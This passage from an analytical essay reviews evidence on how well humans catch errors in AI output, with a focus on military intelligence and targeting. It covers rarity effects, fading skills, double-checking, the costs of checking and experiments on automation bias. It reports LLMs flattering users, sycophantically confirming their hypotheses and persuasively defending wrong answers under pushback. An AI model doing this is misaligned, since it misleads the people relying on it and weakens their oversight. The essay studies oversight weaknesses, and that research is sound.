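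Experiments on visual search show a similar shift. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that searchers missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks ranging from finding a letter T among Ls to screening baggage and medical images. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report more extreme results, a common sign of publication bias.

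It's less clear how far this carries over to a staff officer reading text. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched its definition to include more items, which is the opposite of the effect in visual search. A military reviewer gets little feedback, and most of it probably follows objections, because someone looks up the claims the reviewer disputes but not the ones the reviewer accepts. The disputed claims usually turn out to be true, so this feedback seems likely to discourage objections.

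Rarity also seems hard to counteract. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also raised false alarms.

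A headquarters could try something similar by planting known false claims in summaries and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets with feedback reduced misses, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind was planted. If a headquarters planted only wrong numbers, its reviewers might get better at spotting those but not invented units. The headquarters would also need a reliable way to remove the planted claims before anyone acted on them.

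### Skills that fade

Rarity mainly affects the criterion, but sensitivity can decline too if the reviewer loses the knowledge needed to judge a claim. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft, where a person watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they seldom use it. So an experienced operator may lose skill after years of monitoring, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

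Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Intelligence analysis may have the same problem. An analyst who has written hundreds of summaries knows what a report on an air-defence battery normally contains and may notice when something is missing. Someone who has only approved a model's summaries has had much less chance to learn what belongs in one.

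The operator also loses track of the current situation. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who sees only the finished summary has not had this preparation. Asking for a written record does not guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

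If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person can, the person monitoring it has no good way to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The problem applies more to a ranking of 1,000 possible targets than to a sentence about a bridge, which a reviewer can compare with a report. Bainbridge also says that people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. That limit probably applies less directly to reviewing text, because a page gives a reader more to do than a dial that hardly moves.

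Two of the recommendations are relevant to LLMs. One is that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a fluent false sentence is not an obvious failure. The other is regular practice, either running the process by hand for a short part of each shift or using a simulator. For an intelligence staff, this could mean writing some summaries without AI. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice at dealing with failures. A military that adopts AI to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for that training.

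### What a second reviewer adds

If a second reviewer also misses 30 per cent of false claims, and the two reviewers' misses are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). On average, 1.8 of the original 20 false claims will get through instead of 6. But if one objection is enough to reject a claim, the pair will also wrongly reject about 96 true claims instead of 49.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two officers with the same training who read the same polished text, without opening the sources, are likely to find the same sentences convincing. If each misses a share m of the false claims, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

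m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If m is 30 per cent and the correlation is 0.5, both reviewers miss the same 19.5 per cent of false claims, so on average 3.9 of the 20 get through. If the correlation is 1, they miss exactly the same claims, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Experiments on monitoring automated systems give some reason for pessimism. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students working alone on a simple flight simulation. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to waypoints on a map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had warned participants that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so participants had the information on screen to catch every error.

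On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction significantly changed either number. Training people about the tendency to over-rely on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. People who were told only that they must verify followed 3.31, which wasn't a reliable improvement. None of the training reduced the number of missed events.

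The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so was not a full-time checker, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The participants were students, although Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews. The study of professional pilots had none working alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

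A second person may not help, partly because people work less hard when they share a task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who monitored with a partner cross-checked the system less and found 25 per cent fewer failures than participants working alone. The pair's combined performance was no better than one person's. But when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they each monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than a single person.

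Sharing a task with a machine may have a similar effect. *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes an experiment led by Helene Cymek of the Technical University of Berlin, in which people working alongside a robot paid less attention to detail than people working alone. If reviewers know that software has already checked a summary, they may read it less carefully, so adding the software's detection rate to the human's would overstate how many false claims the two catch together.

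Double-checking is common, but the evidence on it is thin. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine quantitative studies outside healthcare in a search of six databases. Still, the experiments suggest that a headquarters should record each reviewer's results separately. It could also have one reviewer start from the original reports and the other from the summary, which would probably make them less likely to miss the same false claims.

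### What checking costs

People often use AI to save time, but careful checking can use up the time saved. The agent mentioned earlier cut the writing of a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, a saving of about 18.5 minutes. If the report contains ten claims and each takes two minutes to trace to its source, checking takes 20 minutes, which is more than the agent saved.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two analysts who use a model to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first compares the draft with the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst appears to save more time but leaves the two errors for someone else to deal with.

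Review also limits how much a better model can help. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, it said that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the review time limits GPT-5's gain to 3.6 times, even if the model never makes a mistake. Newer models don't remove this limit unless their work is also quicker to check.

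How long should a reviewer keep checking? In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one important error, and a reviewer finds it after κ minutes on average if it is there. Repairing it then costs R minutes, while missing it costs c minutes later on. As the reviewer reads without finding anything, the chance that an error remains falls, and at some point another minute of checking saves less than a minute of expected trouble. This happens when the chance of a remaining error reaches

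κ ÷ (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. Checking is worthwhile only if the model's drafts contain errors more often than that. A reviewer who knows the error rate then checks until the remaining risk falls to 0.85 per cent, whatever the rate was at the start. A better model therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the final product more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking.

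This assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. A reviewer who believes it is a tenth of its true value will save about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the extra errors will turn that saving into a net loss of up to 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this mistake on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers might respond differently.

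The threshold is much lower if an error could kill someone. If c is 60,000 minutes instead of 600, checking is worthwhile until the chance of an error falls to about 0.008 per cent. Lijo calculates that 352 audited drafts in a row without an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent. By the same formula, the lower threshold would require about 36,000 drafts. A staff that gets a new model every few months would probably never finish the count, so it couldn't use this method to justify dropping the checks.

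Machines can do some of the tracing more cheaply. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that fact-checking a short AI-generated article with an AI agent can cost more than 100 times as much as generating it. But with the cheapest models, checking cost a little over 20 cents and generating cost 0.1 cents, so checking was still far cheaper than an officer's time. Web searches made up about two thirds of the cost of checking. On a classified network, the harder problem would be giving the agent access to the right reports.

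The quickest way for a person to check a text is to read it and judge whether it sounds right. This can catch a claim that a brigade has 50,000 tanks, but it can't separate a plausible falsehood from a true claim. If false claims arouse no more suspicion than true ones, sensitivity is zero, and the detection rate equals the false alarm rate wherever the reviewer sets the criterion for rejecting a claim. A reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of true claims will then catch 5 per cent of such false ones, by chance. LLMs probably produce many errors of this kind, since a likely continuation tends to sound plausible.

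People may not notice that their check was too weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

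### When a team does better than either member

A reviewer improves on the machine alone if the review prevents more harm than it causes. In the first example, the reviewer removes 14 false claims and 49 true ones. Leaving aside the time it takes, the review is worthwhile if a false claim does more than 3.5 times as much harm as the loss of a true one. At a hallucination rate of 0.2 per cent and with the same criterion, this threshold rises to about 36. The reviewer can lower it a great deal by looking up doubtful claims instead of deleting them, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes but loses no information.

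The team must also do better than the person working alone. The National Academies committee noted in its report that no model of human-AI teaming had yet quantified the relative importance of different team characteristics. Several theoretical papers from 2026 give at least partial answers, and all of them emphasize how much human and machine errors or information overlap.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who makes a forecast and then sees an AI system's forecast. If the person knows exactly how reliable the AI is and how its errors relate to their own, any new information in its forecast can help. People usually don't know this, especially when models keep changing. Byun and Wilder show that the person can still be sure of improving on average if the AI's forecasts are related to the truth by at least some known minimum amount,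 the two sets of errors are not positively correlated, and the person gives the AI's forecast a suitably cautious weight. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires the AI to be better or the person to be less accurate, in proportion to the correlation.

Byun and Wilder compared human and LLM forecasts on real questions and found that the errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. This matters especially for early warning, because an enemy's bluff may fool both an officer and a model that rely on the same reports.

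*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, people misuse AI advice to some extent, so when their information overlaps a lot with the AI's, advice from a weak AI does them more harm than good. A very strong AI does better without human input. The team outperforms both the person and the AI only when the AI's strength is between these extremes, and this range shrinks as the overlap grows.

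Knowing when to doubt an answer can also help. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses rules that choose between a person's answer and a machine's based on how confident each is. Such a rule can beat the better of the two only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. It works best when confidence is a good guide to accuracy, which is a problem for a model that is equally fluent whether right or wrong. The result doesn't cover discussions that produce new answers, and it assumes that nobody gathers more evidence. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to a reviewer who opens the original report and brings in information that was in neither answer. This is a good reason to spend scarce checking time on sources instead of on a second opinion about the text.

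### Comparison with human-only work

An important objection to all these calculations is that people make mistakes without AI too. Analysts misread reports, copy figures wrongly and overlook documents. Six false claims in 1,000 would be an improvement if a human-only staff produced ten.

In another of Skitka's experiments, students using an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 0.18 of them. But across all 100 events, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the aid prevented more errors than it introduced.

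Whether that is a good trade depends on which errors do the most harm. Students with the aid made about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 routine events, where its prompts were correct. If the six unannounced events had been missile launches, those extra correct responses would have done little to make up for the errors on them. Machine errors may also be harder to correct than human ones, because a sentence invented by a machine has no source to find, whereas an analyst can often say where a doubtful sentence came from.

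A fair test would give the human-only staff the same deadline and its own reviewers, and have auditors check both sets of finished work without knowing which was which. The US Air Force's trials provide some human-only figures for military planning. Lijo proposes reporting the time saved together with the change in the number of errors that get through. For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. This is a reasonable way to judge supply memos. For target nominations, it would mean deciding how many minutes saved would justify a strike on the wrong house, so it seems better to set a maximum error rate first and count the time saved only if the team stays within it.

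## Experiments on civilians and professionals checking AI answers

Researchers outside the armed forces have run hundreds of experiments that compare human-AI teams with people or machines working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 of them, which gave 370 effect sizes. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person or the AI working alone. On average, then, an organisation that knew which of the two was better at its task would have got better results by using only that one.

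The loss came from decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review is fake. On these, the teams performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member. On creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, the teams performed 0.19 standard deviations better. The 34 effect sizes from creation tasks were too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable. Drafting an intelligence summary is a creation task, while approving a target and judging whether each sentence of a draft is true are decision tasks.

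Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 and the team 90. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 and the team 69. A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision, as in Maven. If this explanation is right, human approval will improve decisions less as models become more skilled than the people who approve their output.

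Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the findings for generative AI by having AI agents find, read and code 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies and could have other causes. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some coding errors probably remain.

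These averages mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. To measure how often people catch false answers, an experimenter has to give them answers known to be false.

### Experiments with wrong answers

In an experiment at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

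About a third of the participants worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot inside the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. People used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so their detection rate was 20 per cent and their false alarm rate was 7 per cent.

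People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Overall, those with access were more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. The 14-point fall from the unaided group's score is a better measure of the harm.

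People who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who got a wrong answer from the chatbot adopted it 73 per cent of the time. They replaced it with the right answer 20 per cent of the time and with another wrong answer 7 per cent of the time.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used real hallucinations. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and let them decline to answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of these questions wrong. With no money at stake, people got 27.5 per cent right without AI and 9.2 per cent right with it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence,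 people without AI averaged 30 out of 100 and people with AI averaged 76.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time with it. Whether they had asked for help made little difference. When the model's answer appeared automatically, people declined 1 per cent of questions, compared with 35 per cent without AI. If a model answers when it should abstain, its users seem unlikely to abstain themselves.

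Wrong advice also affects doctors, who have more relevant knowledge than these participants. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

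The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with error-free ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, their first choice was right in about 62 per cent of those cases.

The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

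### When people ignore good advice

Doctors and nurses sometimes reject sound AI advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which an LLM had raised a red alert, flagging something in the clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. The experts rated 92 per cent of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The experts considered 71.6 per cent of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

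*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, suggests one reason. A minority of poor alerts made users lose confidence in the tool, and they then ignored many useful ones. People may also find it easier to dismiss an alert that criticises their decision than to doubt an answer they asked for. Officers in a headquarters could therefore accept false sentences in summaries they requested and also dismiss true warnings they didn't request.

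### What makes a falsehood persuasive

Many researchers suspect that fluent writing makes an LLM's errors more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the last of the five, a question that each student was unsure about, the model persuaded 82 per cent of students when it argued for a false answer and 76 per cent when it argued for a true one. The difference could be due to chance, but the true answer clearly had no large advantage.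 In a later experiment, a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer, so the model's arguments themselves had an effect, even when they were wrong.

The model was even more persuasive when it had a good record. Twenty-four students saw it argue for a false answer after it had been right about the first four questions, and it persuaded 96 per cent of them. A reliable model's rare errors may therefore be especially hard to catch, in addition to the effect of rarity on a reviewer's criterion. Jones and colleagues also found that people followed LLMs 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent of the time.

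A long answer can persuade because it is harder to check. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 BCG consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output on a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model's replies included large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. Walsh recommends checking a model's output outside the chat. This seems right for a military staff too, so an officer who doubts a sentence should open the underlying report instead of asking the model whether it is sure.

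The effect of a confident tone is less clear. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues varied how confident the AI's answers sounded, but both found that people became more confident when they had access to AI. An officer's confidence could also mislead a commander, who may take it as a sign that the officer has checked the AI's answer.

People also readily accept what they already think. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can mislead people without the model producing any false statements. The paper treats sycophancy as a sampling problem in which the user states a hypothesis and the model supplies examples that fit it instead of examples that represent the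 world.

Suppose a person has seen some data d₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how probable it seems, and tells the model. The model replies with an example d₁ that it has drawn from that hypothesis. If the person takes d₁ for independent evidence and updates by the normal rules of probability, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the expected probability of a hypothesis h after the conversation, and the right side is its probability before. Across many people, the conversation therefore does not bring beliefs closer to the truth. But each person keeps getting examples that fit their own hypothesis and becomes more certain of it.

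Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is that they rise by two. An AI agent gave participants more examples over three rounds. An example such as 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it can't show a participant who guessed "rising by two" whether the gap matters.

Among participants using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. That fall was mostly reasonable because about 70 per cent of this group still had the wrong rule. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which makes the comparison less exact, and the experiment had no group without AI.

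These participants had no wrong answer to catch, because the examples fitted the rule. An intelligence analyst who suspects that a brigade is about to attack could have the same problem. If the analyst asks for reports of preparations, a model might cite ten accurate reports and leave out five others that describe the brigade going on leave. Every sentence in the answer would pass a check against its source. The analyst would do better to ask what the brigade is doing, or to ask separately for evidence that it is staying put.

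### Trials of remedies

A good remedy raises the detection rate without raising false alarms by a similar amount. Two of Shaw and Nave's experiments allow a comparison of the two rates. In one, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answer after consulting it.

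| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 25% | 20% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% |
| No payment or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Payment and feedback | 42% | 8% |

Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people caught wrong answers and made them reject fewer right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart rather than just trusting the chatbot less. But they still accepted 58 per cent of the wrong answers. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones. Some of these rejections may be answers they didn't enter in time, and the change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones wasn't statistically reliable. Still, the time limit cut the share of puzzles people solved with the chatbot available from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent.

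Payment alone seems to have much less effect. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In one experiment, which repeated these terms on every question, payment raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 11 to 16 per cent, and the share of "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 per cent. Paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without AI lost about half a cent.

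Feedback has a clearer effect. When Jones and colleagues told students the right answer after each conversation, the students followed a consistently accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the difference was not reliable. This is evidence that students learned which assistant to trust, but it doesn't show that they learned to spot false claims. When an assistant was right half of the time, feedback made students less willing to follow it, and the rate at which it persuaded them fell from 77 to 54 per cent over four questions. But on the last question, which students were less sure about, it still persuaded 71 per cent of those it gave arguments for a false answer.

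Feedback took almost no time in these experiments because the researchers already knew the answers. A military staff often learns the right answers late or never, and late feedback may lead it to the wrong conclusion. In a naval game described in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players who saw the result only at the end often blamed the wrong one of two AI advisers.

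The evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well teams did. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this doesn't show that people caught more errors, since an explanation can also lead them to accept more correct answers. Clinicians who saw a biased AI's predictions were right 61.7 per cent of the time, and adding explanations raised this to only 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations also take time to read, so following a link to the original report seems a better use of a reviewer's attention.

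Showing how confident the AI is made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either, but a rating from other models may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reading a traffic light presumably takes seconds, so this remedy probably takes the user the least time.

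The result may not carry over fully to natural hallucinations, because similar models may share them. The researchers planted these errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. The overall score also doesn't separate errors the doctors caught from good advice they rejected.

Several common precautions weren't enough, although the experiments can't show whether they helped a little, because none compared people who had the precaution with people who didn't. Jones and colleagues had all their participants answer every question before talking to the assistant. This gave people something to compare the advice with, and those who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade, but many still changed a right answer to a wrong one. All participants in the first experiment also read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think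 critically. The doctors in Pakistan had all received 20 hours of training.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer can take much longer than reading a warning, which takes seconds, because the reviewer has to do at least part of the task the AI was supposed to take over. For the summary of five reports about the river crossing, an analyst would have to read all five before opening the draft. That may be worth the time for a target nomination, but it would remove most of the time saved on a routine summary.

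### What carries over to a headquarters

Military reviewers should have some advantages over these participants. An officer who checks a summary against the original reports has an easier task than someone trying to remember the colour of a turtle. The acceptance rates are therefore probably too high for grounded summaries, but they may be more accurate when the officer can't open the source. But the AI in many of these experiments was wrong at least half the time. A military system should be wrong much less often, which may make its errors easier to miss.

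Experienced professionals are misled by wrong AI suggestions less often than novices, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent correctly and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that LLM suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased. The people who gain most from AI may therefore also need the most protection from its errors. A headquarters that has junior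 officers check AI output would be relying on the group that is easiest to mislead.

An officer in a headquarters who might cause a death will probably take more care than someone answering film trivia or with 10 cents at stake. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the Wharton experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully show how people use AI in practice. Even the doctors were working on fictitious patients. But high stakes don't give officers knowledge they lack, and high-stakes decisions often have a deadline.

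Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. Lawyers who file invented citations risk sanctions, yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year. This count doesn't give an error rate, because the total number of filings written with AI is unknown, and some of the filings came from people without a lawyer. But it shows that the threat of punishment doesn't make everyone check, even when checking only means looking up a case.

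These experiments barely tested the effects of fatigue. The number puzzle took a median of 5.4 minutes, and the doctors in Pakistan worked for at most 75 minutes. A watch officer may review AI output for many hours, some at night. Detection rates at the end of a shift are probably lower than those in the experiments, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from these results.

Secrecy is likely to make people accept more false claims. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Limited access hampers machine checkers too. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best model, GPT-5, found 84 per cent of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55 per cent, which implies that about six in ten of its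 warnings were wrong. Lack of access to commercial legal databases limited even the best systems. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look up every citation in a court filing, but nobody has that role for a secret target file.

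## Experiments with cadets, officers and targeting tasks

The participants in those experiments were mostly civilians, and none was deciding whether to attack. Research on military tasks is older than LLMs, but there isn't much of it. In 2004, the engineer Mary Cummings presented a paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support that drew on missile-planning experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite it among earlier studies that were often limited to aviation, narrow samples or automation without AI. They tried to address these limits with a preregistered experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

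### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to tell. After five practice pictures with feedback, they saw ten more for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

After most of these answers, a supposed team member gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The experimenters described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was right.

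People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the aid as well tested raised that share by less than 2 percentage points. Skill at the task mattered more. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index from 0 to 1 combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index switched answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. These people are impressed by AI,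 while those who know nothing about it are wary and those who know a lot have learned where it fails.

The evidence for this curve is weaker than it looks. Under the published coefficients, the 16 per cent figure applies to an index score of 1, but the highest score anyone got was about 0.9, where the curve gives about 19 per cent. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

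Switching also differs from automation bias because it includes changing a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an aid, particularly one described as well tested. The direction of the switches is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among those who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent at low levels of AI background to nearly 70 per cent at high levels.

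The wrong advice in this experiment was a mistaken label, such as calling a crane a missile launcher. It contained no invented facts or argument, and in the easier rounds participants had just seen everything they needed to judge it. An invented sentence in an intelligence summary would be harder to judge.

### West Point cadets and the public

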